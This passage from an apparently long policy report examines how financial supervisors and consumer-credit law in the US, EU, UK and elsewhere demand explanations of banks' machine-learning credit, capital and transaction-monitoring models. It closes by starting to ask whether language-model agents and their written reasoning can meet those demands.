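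A bank has little reason to look for such an error, and the supervisor may not notice it until a recession. If the supervisor refuses a model, the bank can still lend under the standardised approach and loses only the right to set its capital with that model. It therefore seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the bank, and to demand more proof for a model that is harder to check.

The defence is weaker where the burden depends little on the risk. The cost of specialists and validation is largely fixed, so a large bank can spread it over half a million borrowers, while a small bank with an equally good model cannot. An 18-month procedure delays good and bad models alike, which is hard to defend unless the supervisor needs all that time to distinguish them.

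The effects also reach beyond capital, because the regulation requires banks to use their capital models in lending and risk management too. This requirement is meant to stop them from keeping a flattering model just for the supervisor. If a bank may use machine learning to approve loans but has to use a regression for capital, the two models diverge. The respondent with experience of several banks warned that this was already happening and could put banks in breach of the requirement. Under the ECB's guide, a bank that instead uses machine learning for capital but not for internal decisions has to give adequate reasons.

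The authorities have begun trying to shorten the delay. The ECB (2026) announced in March that it was streamlining its supervision of internal models, and the EBA has proposed revising which model changes need approval and which need only notification. These steps could help a bank update a model it already uses, but they will probably help less with a first switch to machine learning, as long as the ECB treats that switch as a material change.

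### A compromise for capital models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting banks make limited use of complex models that perform well. Supervisors could restrict these models to certain risk categories and exposures. Basel III, the current international standard, set a precedent by withdrawing the most advanced modelling options for some kinds of risk.

A restriction to portfolios of many small loans would be sensible because such portfolios produce enough defaults for a bank to test its model, and no single loan can do much damage. Intesa's small-business loans fit this description. Large corporate loans rarely default, and one respondent told the EBA that machine learning is harder to use on portfolios with few defaults because it often needs more data.

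Alternatively, supervisors could set a stricter output floor for complex models, which would limit how far those models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Capital requirements are a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Once Basel III's output floor applies in full, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure given by the standardised approach. If that approach gives €100 million and the bank's own models give €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million. With a floor of 85% for complex models, it would have to use €85 million if all its models were complex.

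A floor works even if nobody understands the model. It limits the harm from an error like the one in the mortgage example and leaves the bank with less to gain from making it. But it treats a safe portfolio the same as one that only looks safe, so a more accurate model may not lower the bank's capital requirement. The bank would then benefit from the model only through better lending decisions.

Neither version of the compromise would make an opaque model's estimates "plausible and intuitive", so EU supervisors would have to interpret Article 179 generously for models the compromise covers, or lawmakers would have to write an exception.

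## What explanation does the law already promise customers?

A bank's explanation of its capital model has to satisfy only the supervisor, but when a lender uses a model to refuse someone a loan, the applicant also has a right to an explanation. US and EU law specify what this explanation must achieve in more detail than DNB has for monitoring systems, and neither names a type of model.

### The American duty to give reasons

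The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give refused applicants a written statement of specific reasons, or at least to tell them how to get one. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, collected the main tests in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022):

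- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a sample form cannot simply tick the closest item.
- It is not enough to refer to "internal standards" or to a score that was too low.
- The lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. The official example is the age of the applicant's car.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

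Congress wanted the notices to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit. It also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals.

In the circular, the CFPB said that these duties apply even when a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify its reasons for a decision. A lender may not use such an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. Lenders may use post hoc explanations, which approximate the model, but the CFPB warned that they must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, which may be impossible for some models.

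In a second circular, 2023-03, the bureau applied the same rule to unusual data. If a lender's algorithm rejects applicants because of their profession, the lender would probably break the rule by citing "insufficient projected income". If the algorithm cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, according to the entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. The withdrawal matters less than it might seem, because the circulars only interpreted existing law and all the tests in the list above come from Regulation B or its official interpretations. A lender that cannot identify its reasons still cannot state them accurately. But lenders no longer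 have a clear sign of how the bureau would treat them.

The bureau also amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The most important removes the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes as liability for practices that look neutral but harm a protected group.

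The change makes the notices less useful against discrimination. Suppose many refusal letters mention purchases at a chain of shops whose customers mostly belong to one ethnic group. Applicants could still see the pattern in the letters, but under the bureau's new reading they would have to show more than an unequal effect on that group.

### A €10 phone contract

In the EU, the main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

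Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, which could leave customers with nobody to explain a decision. The agency can argue that it doesn't make the decision, and the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign, keep or end a contract. The agency then owes the customer an explanation, but the court did not decide what it must contain.

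The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. The agency told her nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna still refused to enforce the decision, so CK sued again.

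The court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which it gave different data the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

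The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

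The explanation must at least let customers understand which of their personal data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which would go further than the American duty, though the release is not binding. The Court suggested that a company could explain a credit profile by telling customers how far different data would have changed the result, but left the Austrian court to decide whether this counterfactual explanation would be enough. The Court did require the agency to explain the difference between the contradictory scores if it had used a different assessment from the one it showed CK.

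Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, because EU law requires a case-by-case decision.

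### Two newer European rights

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are of little help if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision with a model's advice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, covers more of these cases because its right to an explanation applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Under Article 18, the consumer can obtain from the lender, through human intervention, a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also give their view and ask for a review.

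These rules apply from 20 November 2026. Austria has implemented them in a new consumer credit act, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). A directive works through national law, so borrowers in a country that is late to implement it may not be able to rely on it against a private bank. The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, and its right to an explanation does not cover credit agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026.

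The EU's AI Act could help mortgage applicants get an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with no exception for mortgages. If a loan officer sees a red light on the screen and refuses an application, the applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 even if the GDPR and the directive provide none. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right.

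It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not postpone it. But the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones most of the rules on high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, which include credit assessment. The postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirement that a system be transparent enough for a bank to interpret its output, and the bank's duty to tell people that it is using such a system.

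A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies because Annex III lists credit assessment. The lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender could also cite the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in service before the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. If the courts read this literally, a lender could use today's credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

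### One refusal, two letters

Suppose an applicant asks for an unsecured loan of 15,000 dollars or euros. The lender's tree ensemble estimates a 14% risk of default, and the lender automatically refuses anyone above 10%. The table compares the applicant with people the lender narrowly accepted, whose average risk was 9%.

| Applicant's data | Effect on predicted risk | Possible change | Risk after this change alone |
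|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances at 90% of credit limits | +5 points | 50% of limits | 9% |
| Six casino cash withdrawals in three months | +2 points | No withdrawals | 12% |
| One late payment in the past year | +1 point | No late payment | 13% |
| Eleven years with the same employer | −3 points | None | 14% |
| Loan of 15,000 | 0 points | Loan of 9,000 | 9.5% |

Besides the standard notices, the American letter could be very short:

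> We have refused your application for a $15,000 loan. The principal reasons are that your card balances are high relative to your credit limits, that you withdrew cash at casinos six times in the last three months, and that you made a late payment in the past year.

The lender might prefer not to mention casinos, but "account history" would not be specific enough. It has more freedom over whether to list the late payment, because Regulation B does not define how large a factor's effect must be to make it a principal reason. The official interpretations advise against giving more than four reasons. They also let the lender choose among comparison groups, such as all applicants or only those who narrowly passed. As with Shapley values, this choice can change which factors rank highest.

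A European letter has to do more. This version would probably satisfy both the GDPR and the directive:

> Our computer system refused your application for a €15,000 loan. It estimated your risk of default at 14%, and we refuse applications above 10%. It based the estimate on your card balances and limits, cash withdrawals, late payments, time with your employer and the size of the loan. Your high card balances raised the estimate most. Casino withdrawals and a late payment also raised it, and your eleven years with your employer lowered it. We would have accepted your application if your balances had been 50% of your limits, or if you had asked for €9,000. You may ask a member of our staff to explain the assessment and review the decision, and you may give us your own view.

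Under the directive, the lender must promptly tell a refused consumer that it used automated processing and that the consumer can have a person assess the application. It has to give the fuller explanation only when the consumer asks for it.

The two letters would lead the applicant to do different things. The American letter does not mention the size of the loan, because the applicant asked for the same amount as people who narrowly passed. The applicant may therefore spend a year paying off cards without learning that the lender would have approved the equivalent of €9,000 the same day. A European lender might want to send only the sentence about what would have changed the result. The applicant would then not learn that the casino withdrawals had counted, and could not object that a relative had used the card. The CJEU's requirement to identify the data used should prevent this.

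A lender using a complex model can always rerun an application with different data, but the FinRegLab tests showed how unreliable the tools for identifying reasons can be. The American duty is therefore harder to meet with an opaque model, even though the letter it requires is shorter.

### From one customer to the whole model

A supervisor cannot judge a model from such letters alone, even if every one is accurate. Suppose the same lender accepts 5,000 self-employed applicants, and its model predicts that 6% will default. In fact 12% do, so there are 600 defaults instead of 300. None of these applicants receives a refusal letter, because the lender approved their loans. Customers' rights to reasons mostly expose mistakes that hurt customers, but a supervisor concerned with the lender's soundness also has to find mistakes that favour them.

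The letters can still be useful evidence. An examiner could ask for a year's refusal letters, count the reasons, and look for any that appear unusually often in one region or profession. The examiner could also repeat one of the FinRegLab tests on applicants whose letters cite their card balances, lowering those balances in the data and rerunning the model. If the applicants' predicted risks barely fall, the lender would need to explain why it gave that reason.

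Supervisors could use some of these legal standards with little change. The American requirement to give the factors actually used would stop a bank from giving an examiner a plausible explanation that does not match its model. The CFPB does not accept a lender's lack of understanding as a defence, which is close to DNB's argument that a bank does not fully control a system it cannot explain.

The requirement to be concise suits a supervisor much less well. The explanation that the expert in Vienna proposed would be poor for a phone customer but a good start for an examiner, who is trained to use a formula and can compare one person's score with others calculated by the same rule. Such a comparison might also have exposed the contradiction between CK's two assessments much sooner. A bank therefore needs two explanations, because the customer's version will contain too little for its supervisor,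 and sending customers the supervisor's version will break the GDPR.

### Alerts that the bank may not explain

In transaction monitoring, the bank often cannot give the customer any explanation. EU money-laundering law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them, or that it is or may be analysing their transactions for money laundering. If the bank told one of the 300 students from the earlier example that regular payments from a shell company had triggered an alert, the criminal group could change the pattern the next day.

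The laws on explanation allow for this secrecy. The GDPR lets legislation restrict its rights in order to prevent and investigate crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Article 86 also makes an exception where other law restricts the duty to explain. In any case, Annex III does not list banks' money-laundering checks, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

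Many alerts would also fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because an analyst investigates before the bank acts. This is less certain if the analyst almost always follows the score. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but a customer could argue that its reasoning also applies within a bank.

The secrecy is hardest on honest customers. A shopkeeper whose account is blocked after a false alert may not learn which payments caused it, and so cannot show that they were legitimate. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets suggests a partial remedy, where the bank gives the explanation to an authority that can check it without passing it on. But the Court did not rule on money-laundering alerts, and the authority would not know the shopkeeper's business as well as the shopkeeper does.

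## How do supervisors give structure to case-by-case judgement?

A shopkeeper who may not learn why a bank blocked an account has to rely on the supervisor to check the bank's reasons. DNB would make that check without a published standard for explanations. Other supervisors have tried to guide such judgements without setting one definition of a sufficient explanation for every model. They sort explanations into levels, grade models by risk, accept other safeguards when an explanation falls short, or publish examples and findings from their own work.

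### Four levels of explanation

In 2019 the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, studied AI systems with a few volunteer firms. In some of these projects, data scientists from both sides went through the firm's code and models together. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, drew on this work to propose four levels of explanation, on which the ACPR invited comments:

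- Level 1, observation, covers what the algorithm is for and how it behaves from the outside. An information sheet about the algorithm, the model and the data can be enough.
- Level 2, justification, gives the reasons for a result in simplified form, perhaps with a counterfactual.
- Level 3, approximation, describes how the algorithm works, often by inference. The firm applies explanation methods such as SHAP to the model, or analyses its structure.
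- Level 4, replication, proves that the algorithm works correctly. Someone reviews the code line by line and examines all the datasets and the model's parameters.

The levels describe the explanation rather than the model, so the scheme works for any type of model. A bank can explain a small decision tree at level 4 by going through every branch, or at level 1 by saying only that it is a decision tree and naming its inputs. Level 1 is enough where people do not need the details or must not have them, as with the Dutch traffic-light system, which staff might have gamed if they had known the details.

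The level of explanation depends mainly on who receives it and on what could go wrong when AI takes over part of a process that people used to control. Dupont and colleagues suggested levels for several systems that financial firms already used.

| Use of AI | Customer or analyst | Internal control | Auditor or validator | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing compensation for an insurance claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
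| Prefilling an insurance quote | 2 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Calculating solvency | – | – | 4 | 2 |
| Raising alerts for the freezing of assets | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |

Banks must freeze the assets of people on sanctions lists, for example, and may use an algorithm to detect them. An analyst who handles the algorithm's alerts needs only a level 1 explanation, provided the algorithm has not changed how the analyst works. The staff who monitor the system need level 2, because they have to notice if it misses people or raises too many false alarms. Only the specialists who validate a solvency model need level 4, while the board that approves it needs level 2.

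The French scheme settles more than the 2021 Dutch study, in which supervisors marked all ten types of explanation as relevant to themselves. A bank can tell before an examination that its auditor will need an account of how the model works, not just reasons for a few alerts. But the examiner still has to judge the quality of the account. SHAP and LIME could both support a level 3 explanation, although LIME did little better than chance on the complex models in the FinRegLab tests. Dupont and colleagues list qualities for comparing explanations, such as accuracy, conciseness and robustness, but they accept that no explanation will have all of them, and they set no minimum.

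Level 4 adds proof to level 3 but not understanding, because an auditor can reproduce every output of a neural network without learning what drives those outputs. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale oversimplifies the quality of an explanation.

### Grading models by risk

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a grid for supervisors that want to vary their demands from model to model. How much explainability a supervisor might require depends on how complex the model is and how critical its use is. The standard is typically higher for decisions that the firm will probably have to explain to customers or regulators, and for those where a wrong output could be costly. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the proposals, gives the example of an internal chatbot, which does not need to be as transparent as a system that directly affects customers.

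The grid only ranks uses, so a bank can learn from it that a credit model needs a better explanation than an internal search tool, but not how much better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require firms to set acceptable standards of explainability for each relevant use. The examiner would then have a written standard to hold the bank to, but would have to decide whether the bank had set it too low.

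In May 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, published principles for model risk management. A bank has to rate its models by risk and control the riskier ones more strictly. The PRA counts a lack of explainability towards a model's complexity, and so towards its rating. It describes explainability as how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. An examiner could test this by asking a developer to explain the model to a branch manager, though the result might vary with the manager chosen. *FS2/23*, the Bank of England's 2023 summary of responses to a discussion paper on AI, reports that respondents considered the principles sufficient for the risks of AI models but saw areas to strengthen or clarify.

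*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) explains that it applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and to all their models, whatever the source or purpose. Guidelines elsewhere have usually concentrated on capital models, a focus that would leave out most monitoring systems. Firms asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and OSFI added some for each stage of a model's life. It also clarified that the guideline applies in proportion to a firm's size, complexity and risk.

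In earlier work with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI identified four things that determine how much explanation is appropriate: what needs explaining, who the audience is, how much the use matters, and how complex the model is. The list combines the French concern with audience and the two dimensions of the grid. These are good questions, but a bank and an examiner could go through all four and still disagree about how much explanation is appropriate.

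Supervisors disagree more openly about models that banks buy from third parties. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand such a model must not consider it fit for purpose. Japan's supervisor accepts that a bank may have to validate the model using the best information available. The Emirati rule is clearer but could be very restrictive. In a 2024 British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

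### One monitoring model under both schemes

Suppose the bank with a million customers uses a tree ensemble to monitor transactions.

The French examples include alerts for freezing assets but not ordinary transaction monitoring. An analyst can check an asset-freezing alert by comparing the customer's name with the sanctions list, whatever made the algorithm raise the alert. Monitoring alerts come with no such list, so the analyst must work out what is suspicious about the customer. The model therefore affects how the analyst works, and level 2 seems more appropriate than level 1 for monitoring. The lists of features that Dutch analysts received in 2021 would probably meet level 2.

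Internal control also needs a level 2 explanation, by analogy with the asset-freezing system, and an auditor needs level 3. Level 3 matters most for the 300 students who forwarded criminal money. A level 2 explanation could show why one student had a low score, but only if somebody asked about that student. A level 3 explanation covers the whole model, so it could reveal that regular company payments lower the score even before anyone suspected a student. A DNB examiner would presumably want level 3 too.

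On the FSI grid, the model's use is critical because the law requires the bank to monitor every customer and DNB fines banks that do it badly. The model is also complex because it is a large tree ensemble. It therefore belongs near the top of the grid, where a supervisor would require a lot of explanation.

Both schemes would have the bank explain the model thoroughly to its auditor and supervisor, because failing to catch money launderers does serious harm. Neither scheme prohibits the ensemble or specifies how accurate the explanation must be.

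The two schemes treat the analyst differently, because the French scheme gives each recipient a separate level, while the grid gives one result for the whole model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to their audience, but a bank using the grid would have to do this in a separate step. If the bank replaced the ensemble with a ten-variable regression, the grid would require less because the model is simpler, but the French levels would stay the same because the recipients and the harm from a missed launderer would not have changed.

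### Why opaque models face the highest demands

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, "somewhat ironically", grading by risk makes explainability most relevant for the models that lack it. Suppose a bank scores each model from 1 to 3 for both importance and complexity, then multiplies the two scores. Its monitoring model scores 3 for importance. If the model were a regression, it would score 1 for complexity and 3 overall, and the bank would validate it every three years. If it were a tree ensemble, it would score 3 for complexity and 9 overall, so the bank would validate it every year and demand the most detailed explanation, which the developers may be unable to provide. The regression's developers could easily provide such an explanation, but the bank would not require it.

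The bank loses little by asking for less when anyone can read the regression, and it makes sense to check an opaque model more often because it can hide more mistakes. An examiner who accepts evidence other than explanation, such as how the model scores an invented payroll from a shell company, gives the bank a realistic way to meet the higher demand on opaque models. If the bank may use only explanation, the grading amounts to an unwritten ban on opaque models in important uses. CDBF argues that current guidelines, if supervisors apply them strictly, already effectively prohibit the most advanced models.

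Grading also relies on the bank to rate its own models. If developers overestimate how well they can explain a model, they may score its complexity too low, and the bank will then do less of the validation that could have revealed the mistake. An examiner therefore has good reason to look at models with low ratings as well as those the bank considers risky.

### Waivers, safeguards and fallbacks

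Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could let firms use some complex models that do not fully meet the standard for explanation. Such a model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional ones and fall short of the standard only to a limited extent. The supervisor would also consider how risky the model's use was.

The firm would have to provide other safeguards in return. It might frequently test whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, sometimes with outside help, and keep monitoring the outputs. Stricter control of the data and closer human oversight could compensate for some of the missing explanation. A circuit breaker could stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. If a failure could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm might also have to be ready to stop using the model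 as soon as it found a flaw.

A waiver only makes sense if there is a standard to waive. DNB had not defined what counts as a sufficient explanation for monitoring systems, so nobody could measure how far a Dutch bank's explanation fell short, and a waiver would be hard to tell apart from any other favourable judgement. A defined standard would help, but the examiner would still have to decide which gaps were small enough to accept. CDBF warns that the idea of a waiver calls for caution.

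A bank would find it easier to show that a new model performs better than its existing one, even against money laundering. Suppose the existing model catches 600 launderers and a new neural network catches 640 with the same number of alerts. If analysts investigate both sets of alerts, the bank can show that the network catches about 7% more, without knowing that there are 1,000 launderers in all. But an examiner would have to decide whether 7% is significantly better, and neither number includes the launderers that both models miss. The network could also catch more launderers overall while missing a dangerous group that the old model caught, so the examiner should ask which launderers each model found.

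A bank also cannot switch off its monitoring when a circuit breaker trips, because it is still legally required to monitor. Dupont and colleagues consider a fallback necessary for any AI component. A firm that has added AI as a separable part of a process can return to the old process while it repairs the fault. If the AI has changed the process more deeply, the fallback is harder to build and needs its own validation. A bank that has deleted its fixed rules and reassigned the people who ran them may have nothing to fall back on. A circuit breaker also needs a signal to trip it, such as a sudden drop in alerts, and the students' payments would not have produced one.

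One of the French workshops produced a more useful safeguard against misses. An algorithm had partly replaced the staff who first reviewed transactions, which could have made it harder for the firm to notice what the algorithm missed. The firm therefore had some of these staff label cases by hand while the algorithm ran, which also provided new data for training the algorithm. Because money launderers are rare, a bank would still need many such labels or would have to choose the cases cleverly.

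Insurance supervisors have set out similar options. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on how its existing principles apply to AI. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially when those outcomes materially affect consumers or solvency. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. It could also allow a complex system only if it is used with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits.

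If an insurer cannot be confident enough in a system under unfamiliar conditions, it should ensure that the system fails safely or passes the case to a person. For example, a model trained on storm and burst-pipe claims could send its first earthquake claim to a claims handler instead of proposing a payment.

The IAIS leaves open what an insurer should do when even its best tools cannot explain a model well enough. It suggests that the insurer could consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are limited. For highly complex systems that cannot reach the desired level of explainability, it says insurers should consider other measures, such as guardrails and human oversight, and document them. An examiner could cite the first suggestion to ask for a simpler pricing model, while the insurer cites the second to keep an opaque one. The examiner then has to decide whether the other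 measures are an adequate substitute for an explanation.

### Examples of good and poor practice

The FCA, which supervises how British firms treat their customers, has chosen to publish examples rather than write rules for AI. Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* noted that in 2024 the FCA's framework did not specifically address explainability and relied on general duties to consumers. But Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) warns that a firm could breach the FCA's general principles for businesses if it does not understand how its models make decisions.

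Firms welcomed the absence of special rules but found it hard to apply the existing ones to new situations. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. In response, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, industry contacts and AI testing programmes.

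The FCA's guidance focuses on duties to consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026). Explainability is not one of these three areas, although in June an FCA official had listed it among the subjects the regulator was discussing with firms (FOW, 2026). The FCA also warned about relying too heavily on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Such reliance makes explanation harder if the provider keeps the workings of its model secret.

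Firms use a supervisor's examples by comparing their own practice with them. If a supervisor praises a bank for giving its analysts the five facts that contributed most to each alert, and for testing whether the list helps them catch mistakes, another bank that does the same can be fairly confident that its practice is acceptable. A bank that lists three facts, or lists five but has not tested them, has to guess which part of the practice earned the praise. The example settles only cases that closely resemble it, and the examiner decides which cases those are. Examples of poor practice may be more useful, because a firm that recognises its own practice in one knows it has to change something.

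Rundle (2026) complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. Other lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* of supervision and enforcement over failings that the regulator had detected at more than 200 firms. If they are right, firms will have to treat the examples as more than suggestions.

Members of the industry body TheCityUK disagreed about the use of examples when they responded to an earlier FCA review. According to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, some saw value in non-binding scenarios, while others insisted that any clarification must not become rules in practice. DNB's good practices had the same problem. A supervisor can reduce it by publishing several different good practices for the same use, since firms can hardly treat them all as compulsory.

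### Findings from supervision

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, has described its own examinations. On 18 December 2024 it published Guidance 08/2024 on governance and risk management for AI. CDBF regards explainability as one of the guidance's key points for banks. FINMA observed that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify its decisions to investors, clients, employees, the supervisor or an audit firm. FINMA wanted to understand what drove an application, or how it behaved under different conditions, to assess whether the results were plausible and robust.

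A bank can prepare for these questions by naming the main drivers of its monitoring model's score and then testing how the score responds to different conditions. For instance, it could change a customer's employer from a supermarket to a company founded three weeks ago. If the score does not change, the bank has found a problem before the examiner does. CDBF advises Swiss banks to simulate a FINMA audit internally and to set their own explainability thresholds for each category of risk.

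A bank can use FINMA's account to anticipate the examiner's questions, but not to tell which answers will be satisfactory. The account is also little help in telling which models would escape the deeper assessment, because a bank may have to justify almost any important decision to its supervisor.

The FEAT principles of Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), state that firms using AI should give customers channels to inquire about decisions that affect them, appeal against them and request a review. An examiner could use the appeals to choose which decisions to investigate, but they would reveal little about systems that monitor for crime, because criminals the bank fails to detect have no reason to appeal.

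Examiners can also use their own tests. Dupont and colleagues recommend that auditors and supervisors combine a review of a system's code, data and documentation with two ways of testing it as a black box. The examiner can build a challenger model and compare its results with the bank's, or run the bank's model on a benchmark dataset of the examiner's own. A supervisor could, for example, run the same invented payroll scheme through several banks' monitoring systems and compare the results, even if every bank explained its model differently. The supervisor would have to keep the dataset secret and renew it regularly, because banks could otherwise train their models to pass.

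## Can language models and agents meet the requirement?

The credit and monitoring models discussed so far take a fixed list of facts about a customer and return a score. A large language model takes in text and produces text, a word or part of a word at a time. An agent is a language model connected to other software so it can search a database, send a message or start a payment.

Suppose a bank gives an agent its 5,000 monitoring alerts. For each one, the agent reads the customer's file, looks up companies in the trade register, writes two paragraphs of reasons, and either closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. A regression or tree ensemble couldn't write these explanations, but the bank still has to find out whether they are true.

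### Why these systems are harder to explain

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, about eleven million times as many as the neural network described earlier. Nobody could read that smaller network either, so size is only part of the problem. A credit model's inputs have names, such as "missed payments", and SHAP can divide the score among them. But the agent's input is a file of several thousand words, in which "cash" may matter only because of a sentence two pages earlier, so a list of contributions from single words would help an analyst very little.

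The same file can also lead to different decisions. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random in line with those probabilities. Answers can still vary when the random choice is switched off. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, switched it off, gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. The server was rounding its calculations slightly differently depending on how many requests it handled at once. After the researchers rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A bank could make the same changes if it runs the model on its own servers, but usually not if it rents one.

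Variation makes even simple tests more expensive. To learn whether a credit model reacts to a customer's nationality, a validator can change the nationality and run the model twice. Suppose the agent closes an alert 90% of the time for one nationality and 80% of the time for another. Two runs will probably give the same decision. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the validator needs about

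n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

runs of each version. Software can do this cheaply, but the result answers one question about one file.

### What suppliers keep to themselves

Most banks get their language models from a supplier, which may disclose little about how it made them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies on how much they publish about their main models. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, so the secrecy seems to be largely a commercial choice.

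Secret training data can make a bank's tests unreliable. If a validator tests the agent on laundering schemes from published court judgments, those judgments may have been in the training data, and the results will then overstate the agent's ability. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, and the bank's tests of the old one may no longer apply.

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used. A third of all uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. These figures predate most banks' use of agents. A more recent Deloitte survey, cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, covers companies in general and concerns governance instead of understanding. Close to three-quarters of the companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two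 years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

### Can a model's reasoning serve as its explanation?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably described how the model reached its answer, the bank would have an explanation for every alert at almost no cost.

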